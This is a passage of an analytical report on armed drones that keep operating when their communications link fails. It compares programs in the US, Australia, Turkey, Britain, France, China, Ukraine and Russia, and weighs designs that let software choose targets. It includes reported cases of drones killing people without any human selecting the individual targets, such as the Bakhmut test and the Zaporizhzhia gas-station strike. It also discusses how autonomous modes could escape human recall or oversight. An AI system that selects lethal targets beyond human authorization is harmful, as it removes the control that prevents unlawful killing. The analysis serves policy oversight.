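LUCAS is a harder test of whether low prices lead straight to delegation, because it flies too far for fiber and costs little enough to throw away. When the fee for its satellite connection rose, the Pentagon paid it rather than drop the connection, which nearly doubled the cost of each drone, according to Reuters. Retired Rear Admiral Lorin Selby told Aerospace America that terminals on some LUCAS drones allow them to change targets "while keeping humans in the loop". Small satellite terminals have given cheap weapons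 an option that LOCAAS, a search missile with a similar target price, did not have at first.

So far, LUCAS is getting both a link and autonomy. The Pentagon is adding Shield AI's Hivemind software so that the drones can work as a swarm. TWZ expects this to change how much connectivity they need, but reports that the US military still requires a person "in or on the loop" for lethal action.

CCA, which are at the expensive end, are also evidence against a simple link between a drone's price and how much is delegated to it. They carry some of the most elaborate mission software of any US drone, yet the Air Force insists that a person decide on every weapon release.

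Low drone prices encourage programs to buy software that can finish an attack after the link drops. There is much less evidence that they lead programs to let drones choose targets. The pressure toward autonomy should be strongest on cheap drones that hunt moving targets beyond the reach of fiber or a local relay. It would grow if prices fell as planned. On a $2,300 drone, a radio that doubled the chance of success would be worth only $2,300, while another copy of the software would cost almost nothing.

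## What have programs outside the United States asked for and used?

Every country that buys armed drones has to plan for jamming, but few governments say publicly what their aircraft must do when they lose contact. No such requirement appears to be public for the new combat drones of Australia, Turkey, Britain or China. Weapon tests reveal more about who gives permission to fire. In two reported cases from the war in Ukraine, drones attacked with no link through which anyone could have given or withdrawn permission.

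### Two missile shots in late 2025

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, is a jet-powered wingman much like the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. Boeing (2025) announced in December 2025 that a Ghost Bat had destroyed a fighter-class target drone in what the company called an "autonomous weapon engagement". The Ghost Bat flew as wingman to an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft during the test, which took place over the Woomera range in South Australia, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025).

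People made the decision to attack. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) quotes Boeing's description of the sequence. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat after takeoff. An F/A-18F fighter flying alongside identified and tracked the target, then shared the data with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat moved into position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120 missile. Under Pentagon definitions, that would make it a semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how Boeing describes the engagement.

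The shot also depended on a working network, because the drone needed target data from the fighter and permission from the radar aircraft. A jammer that blocked either link would probably have prevented it. Boeing has since released a small bomb from a Ghost Bat over the US Navy's Point Mugu range (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026, *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*). The drone found its own way to a release position while limiting its exposure to simulated threats, and an operator on the ground then authorized the attack. Australia expects to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028 (Arthur, 2026, *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*).

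Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet-powered combat drone made by Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target on November 30, 2025. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) compares this test with the Ghost Bat's and finds one definite difference. The Kizilelma itself detected and tracked the target and guided its Gokdogan missile with its own radar, while the Ghost Bat used another aircraft's data, possibly because it had no radar.

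There is no public information on who authorized the Turkish shot. According to The Strategist, it is very unlikely that the drone fired without permission, because Baykar and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. Its guess is that someone aboard an accompanying F-16 approved the shot.

A drone that can find and track a target with its own radar needs its communications link mainly to receive permission to attack. Baykar says the Kizilelma will eventually fly patrols and interceptions autonomously in designated airspace. The Strategist suggests this may mean zones where anything in the air is an allowable target. If so, a commander would authorize attacks throughout the zone in advance, and losing the link would not stop the drone from attacking. The Kizilelma would then be an autonomous weapon in US terms. Autonomous operation is Baykar's goal, though,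 and Turkey has not published it as a military requirement.

### Britain, France and China

The Royal Air Force calls its uncrewed partners for fighters "autonomous collaborative platforms". The first, StormShroud, entered service in 2025. It jams enemy radars to protect crewed aircraft and carries no weapon, so a lost link affects decisions about when to jam rather than whom to attack. In *Silent vanguard*, Hill (2026) points to differences among the tenders for these platforms, so Britain's approach to lost links may vary by platform. Since 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That wording is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each attack.

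France plans combat drones to accompany the Rafale F5, the next version of its main fighter. The Strategist reports that Eric Trappier, head of the manufacturer, Dassault Aviation, has stressed that the AI in both aircraft will be controlled and monitored. This principle doesn't settle what a drone should do when it loses its communications link. The Strategist predicts that European countries will let their wingmen shoot only with human permission.

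The public evidence on China comes almost entirely from displays and official video. China paraded several uncrewed combat jets through Beijing in September 2025. Its air force has released footage of a stealthy GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter, and in 2020 a state-owned electronics company showed a truck launching dozens of small drones. The parade is evidence that full-size airframes, or at least models of them, exist, and the air force footage is evidence that the two aircraft can fly together. But viewers cannot tell from the footage whether a link was working, how much of the flight was scripted, or who would approve an attack.

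Former US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall has acknowledged that the West would find it harder to maintain human supervision if its opponents had fully autonomous combat aircraft. This is a reasonable concern about what China might do, but it isn't evidence that China has chosen to let its drones select targets.

### What Ukraine's drones normally do

Ukraine and Russia, which have far more experience of jamming than any of these programs, usually counter it with limited automation. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage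 targets entirely by themselves.

Some Ukrainian units routinely use small groups of coordinated drones, according to The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal. A reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and two drones carrying explosives follow. A person marks the area to attack, and the drones coordinate to determine which of them will strike and when. This is mostly task allocation if the operator already knows what is in the area, but it is target selection if the operator does not.

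### The test near Bakhmut

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported that drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, without a person selecting the individual targets. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London.

SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) relays Kokhanovskyy's account of an attack by ten quadcopters. They flew 3 to 5 kilometers toward the front in about 10 minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched a chosen area and attacked what it found. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no connection and sent no video, so nobody could watch. Operators later flew ordinary piloted drones over the area and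 concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Most accounts date the test to about mid-2024. SOFX also places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit the summer of 2023 better.

Nobody has confirmed the story. The Ukrainian defense ministry did not comment, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and told New Scientist, "I would love to operate without that restriction", referring to Ukraine's rule against fully autonomous attacks. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds parts of the story odd (Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*). Testers normally collect data on how a weapon performs, but these drones sent none back. They could also have used a harmless payload to check whether the software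 found its targets, with much less legal risk.

The reported damage is also hard to interpret. If each drone attacked separately, two soldiers and a truck account for about three of the ten. The published accounts do not include whether the others found nothing, missed, crashed or attacked the same targets. No camera recorded the strikes, so the operators had to infer that these drones caused the damage found on a heavily contested front.

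Reports often call the ten drones a swarm, but none describes them coordinating. If they had no links to one another either, nothing would have stopped two of them from attacking the same soldier.

None of these accounts gives jamming as the reason for the test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their own communications link. They would therefore have started selecting targets even in good radio conditions, though the designers may have had jamming in mind, since it is common on that front.

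There are two explanations for why Ukraine did not repeat the test. Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions stalled the project, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. An academic interviewed by New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved works better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. No results have been published, so the only support for that inference is that the test was not repeated. Kokhanovskyy's explanation is firsthand, but it also suits somebody who wants the restrictions lifted.

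Ukraine's restrictions are unclear. UNITED24 Media says that defense ministry rules require people to verify targets in the final stage, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media in March 2025 said there was only a white paper, with no legal force. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on any use of AI in the final stage. Taken literally, that would outlaw the target-locking software that Ukrainian drones use every day, so the rule more likely concerns who verifies the target.

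### Could a person verify the targets in advance?

Sari assesses what the law of war would require if Kokhanovskyy's account were true. Large stretches of the front have practically no civilians. If the operators confirmed before launch that the area had none, the drones did not have to tell soldiers from civilians. Sari therefore thinks the drones may have had less autonomy than the reports suggest.

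That check would have been at least ten minutes old when the search began. Someone walking at 5 kilometers per hour covers about 800 meters in that time, so the operators would have needed a clear margin around the area as well.

Even with no civilians nearby, Sari identifies three problems:

- Verification: a wounded soldier who can no longer fight is protected. The operators had not chosen the individual targets, so the software would have had to recognize such a person.
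- Surrender: if the drones could not recognize a soldier giving up, using them might amount to fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors, which the law forbids. Sari notes that this could be a violation even if nobody tried to surrender.
- Damage to civilian property: the software would have had to weigh the expected damage against the military gain, or at least hold back when it detected a risk.

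An operator with a video link could deal with all three, even if only by calling off an attack. Choosing a smaller or emptier area does little to protect the wounded or those who want to surrender.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The second case is better documented. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe it was operating without human control, and Ruberry (2026) also describes it as fully autonomous in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

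According to Meduza, the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each also had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images it could use to stay on course and the code listing what it was trained to recognize.

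The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where its software was to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The deaths, the date and the place are established, but the evidence about the software comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone flying a fixed route would also not need antennas. The claim that the software chose its own target depends on the Ukrainian interpretation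 of the code.

Even by the Ukrainian account, the software failed while flying the drone to a target and did not mistake three people for propane tanks, so the failure was closer to one of flight autonomy than of target selection. People, not software, had decided to attack a city gas station. With a working link, an operator watching the video might still have saved the victims by steering around the building or turning away.

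"Fully autonomous" may also overstate the case under the Pentagon's definitions. A lawyer could argue that the propane tanks at one particular station form a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The published descriptions do not make clear whether the Russian operators chose those tanks or only a type of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, believes they chose a category of target, not a victim, and argues that holding anyone responsible for such deaths would be hard because criminal law focuses on intent tied to a specific attack.

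### One problem, several answers

| Program | If contact ends | Who authorizes an attack | What is known from tests or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat, Australia | Not public | An operator, in both weapon tests | Destroyed a target drone; released a bomb |
| Kizilelma, Turkey | Not public | Not disclosed; probably a person in the 2025 test | Destroyed a target using its own radar |
| StormShroud, Britain | Not public | Unarmed | In service |
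| Rafale F5 drones, France | Not public | Dassault promises supervised AI | In development |
| GJ-11 and other wingmen, China | Not public | Not public | Parade and official video |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, Ukraine | No link during the attack | People chose only the area | One manufacturer's account |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, Russia | No link at any stage | People chose the gas station | Wreckage and Ukrainian analysis |

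These countries have responded to the same technical problem in different ways. Australia kept a person in charge of each shot and accepted that the shot would depend on a network. Baykar wants a drone that can patrol a zone alone. Russia appears to have built a drone without an operator link, so enemies would have no such link to jam and nobody could recall the drone.

Jamming cannot explain all of this, because the two armies that face the most jamming still mainly use software that locks onto a target a person has chosen. The kind of target probably matters too, since a drone can use stored pictures of the terrain to reach a gas station but has to search for soldiers. The cost of the computer no longer rules out much.

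The gap between these countries may be narrowing. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Former Ukrainian defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza, though no deaths have been reported from those tests. Ukrainian officials still say that people decide when to use lethal force (Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*). But at the London event where Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut test, other officials said the government and defense companies were discussing whether to relax that rule.

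## Do these requirements hand the decision to fire to the machine?

A requirement to operate without communications does not by itself give software the decision to fire. Some people welcome that prospect and others fear it, but both often reason in the same five steps:

1. The link to the operator will fail.
2. The mission must continue anyway.
3. The mission includes attacking targets.
4. Nobody can choose the targets beforehand.
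5. Therefore the machine must choose them.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are read strictly. In the first, "fail" has to mean that the drone cannot reach anyone with authority to approve an attack, including the pilot of a nearby fighter. In the third, the attack has to happen while the link is down. A drone that finds a launcher, follows it for ten minutes and asks for permission when contact returns has continued its mission without deciding to attack anything.

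US programs have asked for parts of this argument, and readers supply the rest.

| Premise | What programs have asked for | What a reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The link will fail | CODE's developers had to plan for a slow link and for disruptions | The drone can reach nobody for longer than the target will stay |
| The mission must continue | Drone Dominance favors drones that can do this; Kendall said armed wingmen would fly home by default | Flying home is unacceptable |
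| The mission includes attack | DARPA wanted CODE aircraft to engage targets under rules of engagement | The attack cannot wait for contact |
| Nobody can choose the targets beforehand | An early stealth drone requirement covered pop-up threats, and LOCAAS was meant to find vehicles by itself | The same is true of this mission |

The "must" in the second premise is a value judgment, because it implies that abandoning the mission is worse than risking a wrong attack. Kendall disagreed. The fourth premise is false for a bridge but largely true for a launcher that has driven off, so a drone might need different rules for two targets on the same flight.

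Official wording also tends to permit delegation without requiring it. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes DARPA's description of its Air Combat Evolution program, in which selecting and prioritizing targets "may be performed by a human" while software handles the maneuvering. The word "may" allows software to select the targets too, but does not require it. Classified requirements could be more explicit.

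### Four ways to build the aircraft

Designers can stop at several points between a drone that never fires out of contact and one that attacks whatever it likes.

| Design | What a person decides | When, and on what information | Can a person withdraw permission after contact ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire without contact | Each attack | Shortly before it, from current images or sensor data | There is no permission left to withdraw |
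| Attack only preselected targets | Which targets | Before the link fails, from a sighting that may be hours old | No, but it can expire |
| Attack a described class within limits | The type of target, the area and the period | Before the link fails, from general knowledge of the area | No, but it can expire, and it ends at the boundary |
| Choose freely | To launch the drone | Before takeoff, with little information about the targets | No |

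A drone that holds its fire can still be useful. Corbett (2025), in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, imagines a reconnaissance drone whose link is jammed. The drone searches areas that its unit marked before launch, looking for enemy equipment on a ranked list. When it recognizes something on the list, it works out the coordinates and flies back toward where it lost contact until it can report them. Artillery can then attack, or the operator can give the drone a new task.

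If the drone finds a launcher 20 kilometers inside the jammed area and flies back at 100 kilometers per hour, its report arrives 12 minutes later. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers per hour could be 8 kilometers away by then. The delay hardly matters for a stationary target. Corbett, an Army intelligence officer, does not rule out including an attack among such a drone's tasks, but the example shows that a unit can continue its mission under jamming without one.

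In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a detailed version of the third design. Commanders would divide a map of the battlefield into cells, rate each cell's risk, and set the maximum autonomy allowed there and when that permission expires. Each type of drone would have a certified rating for each kind of task. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of targets by itself. In a cell containing a hospital, only a more highly rated drone could do so, and any other would need a person's direct control.

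The drone would carry this map and a clock, so it could change modes at a boundary without receiving a message. When a permission ended, it would drop to its most restrictive mode. Carey would also bar a drone from operating autonomously in a cell if its position were too uncertain for that cell. This would address navigation errors, which Directive 3000.09 does not mention.

No US program appears to have publicly asked for a drone that chooses freely. Even in Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test, people chose the area. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about whether to allow the third design and how tightly to limit it.

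### Taking permission back

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from INSS, the US National Defense University's research institute, says commanders must keep the ability to "intervene, redirect or terminate action". If applied strictly to every moment of an attack, that principle would bar a drone that has lost communications from attacking even preselected targets. It would also bar many ordinary missiles, because nobody can recall them after launch.

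The difference is how long the permission lasts, which may be a few minutes for a missile but could be hours for a drone. Suppose a commander allows attacks in an area for 60 minutes. The link fails at minute 10, and an aid convoy enters the area at minute 20. The convoy is exposed for 40 minutes to a drone that nobody can stop. If the permission lapsed 15 minutes after the last contact, the convoy would be exposed for 5 minutes.

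Short permissions have a drawback too. A drone that loses contact half an hour from its target would arrive after its 15-minute permission had expired. The commander could have the 15 minutes start on arrival, but would then be relying on older information about who is in the area. Carey's map has the same weakness, because a drone that cannot receive an update keeps the old map even if a village has filled with refugees since takeoff. Carey acknowledges that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves is "the real work".

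Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, offers the Pentagon a framework for deciding when, where and how to use autonomous weapons. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarizes a similar argument by David Petraeus, a retired US general, and a coauthor. They expect commanders to set boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions in advance. Abort conditions are the nearest substitute for a recall, because they let the drone stop in response to what its own sensors detect. But a commander has to foresee the reason for stopping, and the software has to recognize it. A drone could abort if it detected a bus beside the launcher it was targeting, but it could not learn of a ceasefire that began after it lost contact.

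### How broad can a "specific target group" be?

Under Pentagon policy, a weapon can attack a discrete group selected by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, without counting as autonomous. The operator's selection means less if the software might mistake many other vehicles for members of the group.

Suppose an operator selects a convoy of six military trucks and the drone then loses contact. The convoy can move at up to 40 kilometers per hour in any direction. The area has, on average, one other truck of the same model for every 100 square kilometers, and the software can recognize the model but not the individual truck.

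| Time since the last sighting | Area where the convoy could be | Other trucks of that model | Share of matching trucks that the operator selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | None to search | 0 | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 314 square kilometers | About 3 | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 1,257 square kilometers | About 13 | 32% |
| 60 minutes | 5,027 square kilometers | About 50 | 11% |

The operator's order is the same in every row, but after an hour the operator has never seen about nine in ten of the trucks that fit it. Planners can slow this change by confining the search to one road or requiring the drone to find all six trucks together. Capping attacks at six would limit the damage but wouldn't make the drone better at finding the right trucks.

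A useful test of a target description is whether facts outside the software determine which vehicles it covers. "The six trucks that left the depot at noon" passes, because an investigator could later establish which trucks those were. "Hostile vehicles in the valley" fails, because the drone's software determines which vehicles count as hostile. An air defense battery that analysts know about but cannot locate also passes, although nobody can check its surroundings in advance.

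UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, stresses that autonomy is not binary, and the truck example supports this. But the Pentagon needs a dividing line to decide which weapons go to senior review. A program could avoid that review by defining its target groups loosely. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report from the Dutch peace organization PAX, warns that users of newer weapons may not know exactly where or when an attack will take place, or what might trigger it. Reviewers could ask a program office about all three for each target group it proposes.

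### Necessity, rivals and speed

Goncharuk (2025) argues in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that Western forces need machines that can perceive, decide and act without GPS, outside data or human supervision. Otherwise, Goncharuk writes, their equipment will "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". CSIS likewise describes the "tether", the continuous link to a human operator, as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems.

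The need to operate without communications is a convincing reason to build aircraft that can navigate, replan and finish an approved attack alone. The Defense Science Board argued for much of that in 2012. Scharre's work on CODE gives a reason to hesitate before also letting them choose targets, because even a link as slow as a 1990s modem can carry enough data for a person to approve a target. The argument that aircraft must choose their own targets therefore has to rest on total outages.

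Schwencke (2026) takes the opposing side in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, arguing that the preference for keeping a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". One practical reason for it is that a connected operator can cancel an attack when the situation changes. Supporters of delegation can answer that a communications link is no help once an enemy has cut it, and that a force that always waits for one gives the enemy an easy way to stop its attacks.

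Another argument is that rivals will field such weapons first. The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins 2018), a paper by an Air Force major at the Naval War College, found that such weapons "seem inevitable". Russia appears to have begun using them. Meduza reports that Ukrainian experts who examined the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July believe it picked its final target itself, and that Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones there since May. No comparable evidence about China appears to be public. But the fact that a rival has such a weapon does not show that copying it is the best response. One question the Congressional Research Service suggests to Congress is whether the United States invests enough in countering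 autonomous systems.

If a rival's drones attack faster than people can react, automated defenses may be part of the answer. Carey points to the Navy's Aegis warships, whose commanders choose among preset modes and do not approve every interception. Shooting down incoming missiles over open water endangers few bystanders, so the argument about a rival's speed supports automated defense much better than it supports drones that hunt for trucks.

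Breaking Defense quotes a speaker who called waiting for a human to look at an image and press a button "an eternity at machine speed". That may be true in some fights, but it would be equally true with a perfect link. It is an argument for delegating the decision to fire to gain speed, and a requirement for communications-denied operation doesn't strengthen that argument.

### Would a person decide any better?

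*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. In 2009 Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan during a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, so Ramos authorized an attack. It hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

An advocate of autonomy could also use this story, since a trained person with working radios and air support still made the wrong decision. Ramos responds that software should flag contradictions in the evidence and leave the decision to a person. Many scenes on a city street call for judgment. For example, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos also stresses responsibility, and immediately told the commander that the decision was Ramos's own.

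Carey replies that approval often involves little judgment, and that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) agrees that supervision tends to become rubber-stamping when people trust the software too much and have too little time, but it also warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can be confidently wrong in another. Poor supervision is a reason to give operators fewer decisions and more time, but it does not show that the software would do better alone.

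Carey goes further and calls a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". This overstates the problem. If a drone holds its fire whenever nobody can approve an attack, the safeguard still works when the link breaks, although the commander loses the chance to attack.

Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude and the open ocean. Carey would permit them where there are no civilians or friendly forces. They therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and mainly about ground near the front that looks empty. Even there, a drone cannot determine from a map showing no civilians whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

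The concession also doesn't match current US programs well. Air combat is the first job of the Air Force's wingmen and one of the uncluttered settings where Ramos thinks autonomy could work, yet the service insists that a person decide every shot. The pressure to delegate that decision is greatest for cheap drones hunting vehicles on land, where mistakes are much more likely.

Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told reporters in October that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). He worries more about this overall trend than about any single design. His warning covers intelligence analysis and cyberattacks as well as drones, so lost communications links explain only part of his concern.

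### Does a backup mode stay a backup?

Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who recently said that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". A weapon can meet both requirements if it has one mode with a human in the loop and one without. Critics fear that a mode built for lost communications links will gradually become the normal way to attack.

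An attack mode designed for lost communications would technically be available even when the radio works. The software that searches for and attacks targets is the same in both cases, and only a condition in the code or a setting keeps it switched off. Unless the software treats chosen silence differently from jamming, an operator could meet that condition by turning off the radio, and a commander could do it for a whole group by ordering emissions control.

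Whether forces would use the mode this way is harder to establish. Two reported cases support the fear that they would. PAX describes a UN report that Kargu drones in Libya, which soldiers normally control remotely, had been programmed to attack without contact with an operator. This suggests that a remotely controlled weapon can also have an autonomous mode, but it doesn't show that anyone used that mode while a link was available. The drones in the Bakhmut test reportedly cut their own link, which is closer to what critics predict, but the only source is their manufacturer. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is now testing other drones that select their own targets, though it is unclear whether operators can contact them during an attack.

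Units also have an incentive to use the mode when there is no jamming. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, partly because it compensates for unskilled operators. But this advantage comes from steering the drone to its target, so a person can still choose the target.

Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal, describes how the decision to fire could pass to machines without anyone ordering it. A software update can greatly expand what a fielded weapon does within a week, and commanders under pressure may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before formal rules cover it. Mako wants the Pentagon to specify when humans can be taken out of the loop.

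Other evidence points the other way. LOCAAS began as a weapon without an operator and later gained one. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that a Ukrainian interceptor drone automates 95 percent of the process of shooting down Shahed attack drones, yet an operator still selects the target, even though the targets carry no people and automating the last step would be relatively easy to defend. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a 64-drone interceptor battery that also needs a person only at the last step, "for now."

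US rules make it somewhat harder to hand the decision to fire to the machine. Senior officials have to review a weapon with an autonomous mode, even if that mode is meant to be used rarely. Congress has also required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and, through 2029, to report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. As described, these rules do not require anyone to count how often a weapon attacked by itself while its operator was available.

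That count would be the most direct evidence for or against a ratchet, and drones could easily collect it. Each drone could record when it entered the autonomous mode, whether it was still receiving a signal, and whether someone on its own side had switched off the radio. Designers could also make the drone leave the mode and request approval as soon as contact returned, even during an attack. Testers can check this by restoring the link a few seconds before the drone is due to fire.
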